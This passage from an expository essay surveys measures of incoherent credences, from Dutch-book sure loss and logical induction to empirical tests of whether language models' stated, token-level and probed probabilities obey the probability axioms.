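| Divided by what the agent puts at risk ($1.20 and $9.50) | 0.17 | 0.05 |
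| Divided by what the opponent puts at risk ($0.80 and $0.50) | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The agent with two horses is more incoherent by two of these ratios, and the agent with ten horses is by the other. If we limit each stake to $1 instead, the measure is the sure loss itself, and the agent with ten horses is again more incoherent.

Some of these measures give odd results. An agent with credence 0.01 in a contradiction will pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the contradiction is true. It is certain to lose that cent, so its loss divided by the amount it put at risk is 1. An agent with credence 0.9 in the contradiction also scores 1, although its mistake is far larger. Dividing by the total stake of $1 gives the more sensible values of 0.01 and 0.9.

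But dividing by the total stake counts only the worst violation. If the rain agent also has credence 0.9 in a logical truth, the opponent's best strategy is to stake the whole dollar on that, for a sure profit of 0.10. The agent could then correct its credences about rain without lowering its score. Staffel prefers to limit each stake separately, so that the same correction lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.10. However, this measure grows with the number of propositions, so it is fair only for comparing agents with credences in the same propositions.

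Schervish and colleagues also measured how incoherent it is to test every hypothesis at the 5% level, a common statistical practice. Suppose a statistician wants to know whether a quantity is 0 or 1, has one noisy measurement of it, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the 5% test is best for someone who began with probability 0.76 that the quantity is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who began with 0.67. A statistician who always uses the 5% level therefore acts as if the initial probability of the hypothesis depended on the precision of the instrument. By trading one test for another, an opponent can guarantee a profit of up to 8.3% of what the statistician puts at risk.

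### When less incoherence is better

A measure of incoherence doesn't explain why an agent should want a lower score. Staffel contrasts getting a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing, with learning a language, where every improvement helps. If coherence were like the job, an agent that could never be fully coherent would have no reason to become less incoherent.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that for suitable pairs of incoherence and accuracy measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One way is to move straight toward the nearest coherent credences. If the rain agent moves halfway there, to 0.575 in rain and 0.475 in no rain, its Brier score falls from 0.41 to about 0.406 if it rains and from 0.61 to about 0.606 if it doesn't. Its sure loss per dollar staked falls from 0.05 to 0.025. If the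 agent instead only lowers its credence in no rain to 0.45, its sure loss also falls to 0.025, but its Brier score if it doesn't rain worsens to about 0.66.

For the Brier score, the squared Euclidean distance to coherence is the largest improvement in accuracy the agent can be sure of. The projection proof showed that moving from c to the nearest coherent set c* improves the score by at least |c − c*|² in every case. No other move guarantees more, because moving to any other set f improves the score by an average of |c − c*|² − |f − c*|² when the cases are weighted by the weights that make up c*. The rain agent could therefore be sure of improving its score by 0.005. An agent further from coherence could be sure of a larger improvement, but it may still be more accurate than the rain agent.

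Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that a smaller sure loss doesn't always mean better decisions. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, improves its Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 in both cases and removes the sure loss. Now offer it a choice between two options:

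- A safe option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails
- A risky option worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails

Given the chances, the risky option has an expected value of 4.6 and the safe one 3.8. If the agent decides by its credence in heads, giving tails the remaining 0.8, it correctly takes the risky option, but it switches to the safe one once its credence in heads rises above ⅓. If it decides by its credence in tails, it chooses correctly only when that credence is above ⅔, which it never reaches in moving to 0.5. So for this choice, moving toward the nearest coherent credences can make the agent's decision worse but cannot improve it.

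The agent should instead move toward 0.2 and 0.8. Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy but replaces sure loss with strictly proper scores for how well credences guide decisions. If the scores for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some path toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both. As Jackson explains, Staffel also considers measuring the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy *all* the norms of rationality. If one of those norms is that credences should match known chances, only 0.2 and 0.8 qualify. This seems the right answer for the coin, but the measure requires agreement on what the other norms are.

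### Repairing one violation at a time

A reasoner that can't check everything will usually fix violations as it finds them, and fixing one can create others. Suppose the rain agent is sure that any rain will come with wind and cold. It has credence 0.6 in rain, in "rain and wind" and in "rain and cold", but 0.5 in no rain. Lowering its credence in no rain to 0.4 would make all four credences coherent. If it lowers its credence in rain to 0.5 instead, its credences in rain and no rain sum to 1, but it is now more confident in each conjunction than in rain. With stakes of up to $1 on each proposition, the agent's sure loss doubles from 10 cents to 20, and its Euclidean distance from coherence rises from about 0.087 to 0.1.

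Changing both credences equally avoids this. With 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, the distance falls to 0.05, even though the credences in the conjunctions are still too high. Dragonevskiy proves that if an agent enforces only some of the coherence constraints, by moving to the nearest credences that satisfy them, its Brier score improves in every possible case. By the same geometry, its Euclidean distance from coherence never increases.

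Even then, they may leave violations that weren't visible before. We can restate an example from De Bona and Finger with credences of 0.6 in "rain and wind", 0.5 in "rain without wind" and 0.8 in rain. Only the first two conflict with each other, because they sum to more than 1. Lowering 0.6 to 0.5 resolves that conflict but produces the three credences described earlier, which are incoherent together although any two of them are coherent.

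An agent also has to draw conclusions and learn while it is still incoherent, and *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) proposes that it should do this without becoming more incoherent. In the paper's example, Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not B. If they learn B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both are already open to a sure loss, so the standard betting argument for conditionalization doesn't favor either plan. But Jane's plan, unlike Clara's, adds no incoherence. The smallest repair, measured by the sum of the changes, raises the first two credences by a total of 0.1. Raising each to 0.45 makes the probability of A given B 0.5, but no repair of that size makes it 0.3.

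Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. To see how luck could matter, suppose an agent's only incoherent credences are about what will happen if it rains. If the agent learns that the day will be dry, those credences no longer matter. If the agent learns that it will rain and divides those credences by its old credence in rain, the errors grow. Two equally incoherent agents could end up with very different amounts of incoherence because of the weather. This is a good reason not to judge how well an agent reasons by a single score, but the score may still accurately measure how incoherent the agent's current credences are.

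### Logical induction

All these measures assume that whoever applies them knows which cases are possible. Logical induction is a standard for a reasoner that is still working this out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day, while another process gradually proves theorems. Each day's probabilities serve as the prices at which traders can buy or sell shares in the sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

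The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time means that the time the strategy needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The criterion has this restriction because a trader that could instantly see every mathematical truth would beat any computable market.

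Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion values a trader's shares before proofs arrive by considering every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or", "not" and the theorems proved so far. Under this rule, even a sentence that nobody can ever prove may keep a probability above 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this rule with a market that pays only when someone proves a sentence, where prices would reflect whether the sentence is provable rather than true.

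Suppose the market prices a sentence at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5 every day. A trader who sells one share of each every day takes in $1.10 and owes $1, whichever is true. The trader's profit grows by 10 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. But if the market corrects its prices after a million days, the profit stops at $100,000, which the logical induction criterion allows.

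The same reasoning explains why a logical inductor must learn to give theorems high probabilities before anyone proves them, if they belong to a series that follows an easily computed pattern. If it kept underpricing the series, a trader could keep buying the theorems cheaply and collecting as the proofs came in. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2017) adds that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

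A logical inductor's probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, but the criterion sets no deadline for correcting a particular mistake. A logical inductor may assign any probabilities for the first million days, so no finite set of answers can show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. By contrast, a handful of credences is enough to compute a sure loss or a distance from coherence.

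## Which quantity in a language model the arguments apply to

Measures such as sure loss and distance from coherence are computed from a list of credences, so to apply them to a language model, we first have to decide which numbers count as its credences. The three candidates are the token probabilities the model computes for the next piece of text, the probabilities it states when asked how likely something is, and the readings of probes trained on its internal activations. These can disagree, and the arguments for probabilism don't apply equally well to all of them.

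### Token probabilities

Token probabilities also determine the probability of any longer string of text. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.0001 as the first word of a text. Given the words before each one, it gives "is" a probability of 0.05, "in" 0.02 and "France" 0.3. Multiplying these gives the probability of the string "Paris is in France", which is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.3, or three in a hundred million.

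These numbers are coherent by construction. The probabilities at each step sum to 1, so those of all possible four-word openings do too, and the probability of any set of openings is the sum of the probabilities of its members. But they are probabilities of propositions about text. Three in a hundred million is the probability that a text opens with "Paris is in France", and a model could assign it while answering every question about the location of Paris correctly. The string "Paris is not in France" might be a thousand times less likely, and the two probabilities would still sum to almost 0, because most texts open in some other way. "Paris is the capital of France" implies that Paris is in France, but people write it more often, so it may well be the more probable string. If these were credences about Paris, the model would then violate the rule that a proposition is never more probable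 than what it entails.

To get closer to a credence, researchers ask the model a question and look at the probabilities of its possible answers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider three ways of doing this. Suppose that after "Will it rain tomorrow?" a model gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.09 to equivalents such as "sure", 0.36 to "No" and its equivalents, and 0.10 to everything else. Its credence in rain could then be:

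- the probability of "Yes", which is 0.45
- the probability of all affirmative answers, which is 0.54
- the affirmative share of all affirmative and negative answers, which is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6

Keeling and Street reject all three. The first doesn't count other ways of saying yes. The second lets irrelevant words such as "triangle" take probability away from both answers. The third leaves out such words, but it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes to rain. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

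Rewording the question can also change the result. If the third method gives 0.6 for "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.5 for "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", these are the rain agent's incoherent credences, even though the token probabilities after each question sum to 1. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, are more optimistic and propose an account of credence based only on next-token probabilities. Any such account needs a rule for choosing the wording.

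### Stated and sampled answers

When a model writes "60%", the program has picked those tokens partly at random, and another run might produce "70%". Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence. One can instead ask many times and look at the distribution of answers, but that distribution depends on settings the user controls, such as the *temperature* T. The program in effect raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model is asked whether it will rain, and "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, then "Yes" has a probability of about 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2. The model's weights are the same at all three temperatures, so these probabilities cannot all be its credence in rain.

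Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from all tokens. That removes the distortion, but they still find no reason to expect the frequency of an answer to match a credence. How often people give an answer often doesn't match their credence either. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and has to guess yes or no would sensibly guess yes every time.

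The probabilities a model states may also not reflect its own degrees of belief, because a model trained on human text may write the number that a well-informed person would write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which language models plausibly lack. If they are right, a model that writes "60%" is not reporting anything, although a reader may still find the number useful as a forecast.

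### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

A probe's reading doesn't depend on how the program picks tokens, but a probe can pick up many things besides belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The readings should be mostly right on questions that have settled answers and that the model should be able to answer. Otherwise, beliefs would not help explain why the model performs well.
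- *Coherence.* The readings should roughly obey the probability axioms, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to logical combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation in producing its output. Experimenters can check this by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse.

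They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, the classic arguments conclude that rational degrees of belief are coherent, and beliefs that explain a model's success should resemble rational ones. Second, a measurement method that finds strong belief in "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should also find it when the two halves are swapped, and strong belief that Paris is in France should let us infer strong disbelief that it isn't. Third, without coherence we cannot describe the model as having roughly one view of the world.

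Only the first reason depends on whether the arguments for probabilism apply to language models, but the other two support a weaker requirement. We could make the inference about Paris using any scale on which a sentence's reading falls as its negation's reading rises, even if the two readings don't sum to 1.

Experimenters can test for coherence without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. However, coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs. A probe that tracked what is true in a novel would be just as coherent as one that tracked what the model takes to be true of the real world.

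### Bets and preferences

The betting argument applies only to an agent with something to lose. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a model bets but cannot pay it, and that it might not care about money even if we could. Payment by Brier score has the same problem, because it encourages honest reports only from an agent that wants the money.

De Finetti's theorem still holds for any numbers that someone uses as prices. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, and a company uses them to price tickets that pay $1 if correct. The company would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together return exactly $1. It therefore has a good reason to want coherent numbers, but the loss doesn't show that the model is irrational.

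Ramsey's and Savage's arguments require stable preferences over a wide range of options. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that language models had such preferences, and said the models did no long-term planning and had no robust way to affect the world. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* (If Anyone Builds It) suggests that in mid-2025 it still didn't quite make sense to speak of "the preferences" of such systems, and that their behavior probably came from a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms.

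The description of language models as unable to plan or act is out of date. Developers routinely run them as agents. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results, often over hours. Such an agent makes choices that can lose or save time, and we can sometimes infer a credence from them, as Ramsey did with his traveler. Suppose a coding agent has a likely fix for a bug. Applying the wrong fix would waste ten minutes, but the agent can first run a test that identifies the right one. If it will run the test only when the test takes four minutes or less, its credence that the fix is right is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

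This calculation assumes that the agent is trying to save time and values a minute equally in every decision. The instructions may give it that goal, so the stakes no longer have to be money. But an agent that tests for longer when told to "be careful" may have changed how it values errors rather than how confident it is. Savage's axioms also require that its choices not depend on how we describe the options. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines whether models act on plans in games, and finds the evidence suggestive but not decisive. We can therefore use agents to test the premises of the preference arguments, but those premises may not hold.

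### Plausibility without stakes

Cox's argument avoids these difficulties because it requires only a number for the plausibility of each proposition given some information, which we can supply in a prompt. Token probabilities of answers, stated probabilities and probe readings could all serve as this number.

The theorem doesn't fix the scale, so raw scores need not sum to 1. Suppose a probe gives "it will rain" a score of 0.41 and "it will not rain" a score of −0.41. If the scores are logarithms of odds, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. But changing the scale can't fix every failure. If "rain and wind" scores higher than "rain", it will still do so after any change of scale that preserves order.

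*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) cites Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument as grounds for testing whether a model's confidences in the possible answers to a question sum to 1. Cox's theorem alone does not justify this test for raw scores. But the test is fair for stated probabilities, because "60%" is already on the probability scale.

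If rephrasing a sentence changes its score, the scores violate Cox's assumption that logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, so his theorem can't be used to show that the scores can be rescaled into probabilities.

### Truth and text

The accuracy argument requires judging credences against the truth, but it doesn't require choices or preferences over bets. The first stage of training instead judges a language model's probabilities against text. The model's penalty is its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This scoring rule is strictly proper, so it rewards the model for matching how often each continuation occurs in the training data.

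Suppose that 70% of the texts that complete "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" and the rest with "invisible". Although "visible" makes the sentence false, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has a lower average log loss (0.61) than one that gives it 0.01 (3.23). If we apply the accuracy argument to token probabilities, the conclusion is that predictions of text should be coherent, and the model's already are.

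Hofweber and colleagues use a similar contrast to argue that a model trained only on text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, but someone who imagines being head chef at a restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one. Representations in a purely text-trained model are defective only if they make it predict text badly, and a simple but false picture of the world might even produce the best predictions. Such a model would be *arational*, like a toaster, rather than *irrational*, like a person with contradictory beliefs. But developers usually train models further. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if developers reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard for the model's internal states. They conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others.

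Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. That is enough to make accuracy worth measuring, but Joyce's argument also requires truth to be the standard for the model's representations. If a model represents truth only as a means to predicting text, the standard is prediction, and an incoherent representation that predicts text well meets it. Further training with human raters brings the standard closer to truth, although raters can reward only what seems true to them.

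### Do models have beliefs at all?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged caution about applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to these systems. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the conclusion some readers drew from this, that a model is merely a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He asks instead when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word was originally used for creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats for systems that can see, retrieve web pages or run programs, such as a coding agent that runs a test and changes its plan, and fewer still for robots.

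Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough. This view requires patterns in behavior but no particular internal state for each belief, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the view to language agents, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman take the same approach to chatbots, attributing to each the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals the prompt adds.

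In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to leave open whether a system really believes anything. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief. We could define quasi-credences in the same way, and every test of coherence would still apply.

The choice of theory matters more when a model fails a test. On an interpretationist view, we attribute beliefs by making the best rational sense of a system's behavior, so a system must be somewhat coherent to count as having beliefs. Mild incoherence is an error, but a severely incoherent system would have no beliefs to criticize. Someone who identifies beliefs with internal representations can more easily accept that a model has thoroughly incoherent beliefs, provided that the representations function as beliefs.

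### Whose credences?

A coherence test also assumes that all the credences belong to one believer. If one person has credence 0.6 in rain and another has credence 0.5 in no rain, a bookie can make a guaranteed profit by betting with both, but the two people can both be rational. If a model gives these two answers in separate conversations, we need to know whether they come from the same believer before we can call them incoherent.

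The trained network is one candidate for the believer, but it behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is another, but one computer may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may run on several computers. Chalmers favors a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, and that entity can continue even if the company switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so nothing that could be a believer persists through it.

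Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses stored activations from earlier in the conversation. They tested this on a conversation that had led a model to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. They then altered the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the transcript, and it called itself a language model in all ten trials.

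They also propose two views on which the believer is a *persona*, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. On the first view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation can contain several minds, one after another. On the second, a mind consists of the mechanisms in the network that produce a persona's behavior, so the same assistant can appear in millions of conversations.

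When a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim about the weather in one new conversation and 0.5 to its negation in another, the answers may show incoherence if the believer is the network or the assistant persona across conversations, but not if each conversation has its own believer. Asking both questions in one conversation avoids this problem, but the model can then see that it wrote "60%" and subtract from 100, which would make its answers coherent even if they would otherwise not have been. Separate conversations seem the better test even for those who think each has its own believer. The two believers would share the same training and the same information about the weather, so any disagreement would have to come from the wording or from chance, and neither is a good reason to change a credence.

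### What a failed test shows

If a single believer's answers violate the axioms, then either its beliefs are incoherent or the instrument doesn't measure them faithfully, or both, as Matta and colleagues explain. Suppose a model has credences of 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain, and a slight tendency to say yes to any question. If this tendency adds 0.05 to both measurements, the readings are 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.1 even though the model's credences are coherent.

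Matta and colleagues propose checking whether the readings stay the same when the wording changes. They attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs if the readings stay the same and still violate the axioms. This check is useful but not sufficient, because a tendency to say yes could add 0.05 to the readings under every wording, which could make them incoherent even if the model's beliefs are coherent.

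Their own main result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. They sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence in an answer by the share of samples that agreed with it. The questions had two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's country of birth. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step after being told the correct result of the first. Matta and colleagues regard this as genuine incoherence in the model, on the grounds that the second step alone is easier. But the same measure of confidence changed by 0.16 on average when they rephrased a question, so it fails their own check for faithfulness. (The differences between paraphrases grew when they took more samples, so they are not just sampling noise.)

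A coherent agent could also fail this test. Suppose it is 95% sure that a film is by a director it knows was born in France, but someone else directed the film. Its confidence that the film's director was born in France is at least 0.95. When we name the real director, whose birthplace it is less sure of, its highest confidence in any country might fall to 0.6. The test counts this drop as a violation, although conditionalization could require it.

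Passing a coherence test can be as uninformative as failing one. Matta and colleagues note that sampled shares always sum to 1. If 10 of 16 forecasts are for rain and 6 are for a dry day, the shares are 0.625 and 0.375, and any other split would also have satisfied the complement rule. The affirmative and negative shares of token probability after a single question always sum to 1 too. A probe designed so that its outputs for a sentence and its negation sum to 1 will also satisfy the rule, even on random activations.

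Extreme scores can also hide incoherence. When Matta and colleagues asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct, it nearly always gave a number close to 1. These numbers almost satisfied the product rule, with an average error of 0.06, because 1 × 1 = 1. But the model also gave a probability close to 1 for each of several conflicting answers to the same question, so the sum of these probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

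To detect a violation of the complement rule, an experimenter therefore needs to measure the probabilities of a statement and its negation in a way that doesn't force them to sum to 1. For sampled answers, this means asking "Will it rain tomorrow?" in one set of conversations and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" in another. The share of "yes" answers could then be 60% in the first set and 50% in the second, for a total of 110%.

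## Testing the probabilities that models state

To test the probabilities that a model states, experimenters ask it about related propositions in separate conversations and check whether its answers satisfy an identity such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If the model answers "60%" for rain and "50%" for no rain, the sum is too high by 0.1. To interpret this error, we also need to know how much the answers vary when nothing relevant changes, and which kinds of incoherence the identity can detect.

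### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs described the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and the rest concerned politics and society. For each pair, the models gave probabilities for A, for B and for combinations of the two. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that give zero for any coherent agent, such as:

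P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The first identity has two positive terms and two negative ones, and the models' answers roughly satisfied it. The second has an extra positive term, and the models' answers summed to more than zero. The excess was larger for identities with two extra positive terms, and people's answers show the same pattern.

An agent would produce this pattern if it pulled every probability toward ½. In one psychological model, the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation centered on ½. If p is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

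N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.6 for rain, 0.2 for wind without rain, and 0.8 for "rain or wind". The answers will average 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. The answers for "no rain", which has an underlying probability of 0.4, will average 0.42, and 0.58 + 0.42 = 1. An agent of this kind satisfies the complement rule on average but violates additivity, so an experimenter who tested only negations would miss its incoherence.

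The results don't establish that language models work this way, because they also fit a rival theory in which random noise distorts coherent probabilities. An agent that always answered 0.5 would show a similar pattern. The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

### Trading against a forecaster

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of real events with ten checks, including the complement rule, the conjunction bound, the product rule and agreement between paraphrases. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles and used a language model to generate related ones. Most of their forecasters, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 500 sets of related questions for each check.

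To compare violations of different rules, they imagined a market maker that opens at the model's probabilities and changes its prices as people trade. Someone who moves the price of a true proposition from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p dollars. The size of a violation, V, is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If a proposition has probability a and its negation b,

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

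For the rain agent's 0.6 and 0.5, V is about 0.01. The trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns a cent whether or not it rains. Paleka and colleagues used this same pair to set their threshold, so a set of forecasts fails a check if V is at least 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also differ from a total of 1 by 0.1, but their V is about 0.06.

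OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, failed the complement check on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of those from news articles. It also failed on 56% and 53%, respectively, of the paraphrase pairs, in which both questions meant the same thing. Much of its apparent trouble with negation may therefore have come from a general inability to answer consistently.

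### Probabilities that depend on an unstated fact

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates these two problems in a test of seven recent models. The test checks whether each model's answers obey the law of total probability when the probability of a claim X depends on a condition Z that the model has to infer.

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model sees the sources' track records, but the item does not reveal which sources are careful. One of them, the Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probabilities are:

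- 0.258 that the Gazette is careful, and 0.742 that it is careless
- 0.114 that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and 0.374 if it is careless
- 0.307 that the plant will close

The model gives each of these five numbers in a separate conversation. Combining the first four gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which matches the fifth. A model's *decomposition*, D, is the probability of X that its other answers imply.

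Potash compares D with the model's direct answer in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The *residual* is

r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of D.

Suppose a model gets the first four numbers right but gives the plant a 0.35 probability of closing when asked directly. Its residual, in log-odds, is −0.619 − (−0.814) = 0.195. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For comparison, the rain agent's credence of 0.6 in rain differs by 0.41 in log-odds from the 0.5 implied by its credence in no rain.

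Other items involve diagnosing a fault from an inspection log, or judging a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are true. Some versions state every probability, while others use phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A model's residual may be large only because its answers change with the wording. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals for an item are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average zero, which looks like noise. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they average 0.3, and the model's direct answer is higher than its other answers imply, whichever wording is used.

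An average of three noisy numbers is rarely exactly zero, so Potash subtracts the amount that noise alone would contribute. If r̄ is an item's average residual and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over items,

persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

or 0 if the subtraction gives a negative number. For the two items above, the average of r̄² is 0.045 and σ² is 0.05, which gives a persistent residual of about 0.17.

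| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
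| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their decompositions by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's seems to be mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's incoherence persists across wordings, so asking again does not remove it. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few. Its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual because squaring gives large errors more weight. The intervals are too wide to show whether GPT or Opus is more coherent, because the persistent residuals are based on only 83 sets of questions.

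When an item gave every probability and required only a calculation about sources or faults, all seven models were nearly coherent. The largest residuals came from verbal descriptions of claims with several parts, where they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. No single correction would fix this, because Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the values its decompositions implied, Gemini's tended to be lower, and each model's errors varied from item to item.

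The models also passed simpler tests, with the probabilities they gave to the possible values of Z typically summing to within 0.02 of 1. So even when its probabilities come from separate conversations, a model can satisfy the complement rule and still be incoherent when it has to reason through an intermediate fact.

One group of items applied the same test to interventions. For example, a table showed how many batteries from two production lines kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Technicians had used slow charging more often on one line's batteries, so the slow-charged batteries might have done well partly because of the line they came from. Finding the effect of charging every battery slowly therefore requires averaging the two lines' success rates under slow charging, weighted by each line's share of all the batteries. The models nearly always did this correctly. In one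 exception, DeepSeek gave 0.6735, the raw success rate among slow-charged batteries, although its own answers about the two lines implied 0.605.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT and Opus reasoned the least, while DeepSeek reasoned the most and ranked third in coherence. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within a single model. Wordings that led to more reasoning produced residuals of about the same size. The correlations between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero. Every model did some reasoning, though, so we can't tell from this how coherent they would be with none.

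### Changing the form of the question

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) changed the form of the question as well as its wording. They studied Jev, a *typed-decision model*, which returns a probability for a yes/no question instead of writing text. In each of 160 items, exactly one of three labels applied. For example, a passage could support a statement, contradict it or leave it open. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three was right. They put the same questions to an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B. For the yes/no questions about a label and its negation, they recorded both the probabilities Qwen assigned to the tokens "yes" and "no" and the probabilities it stated.

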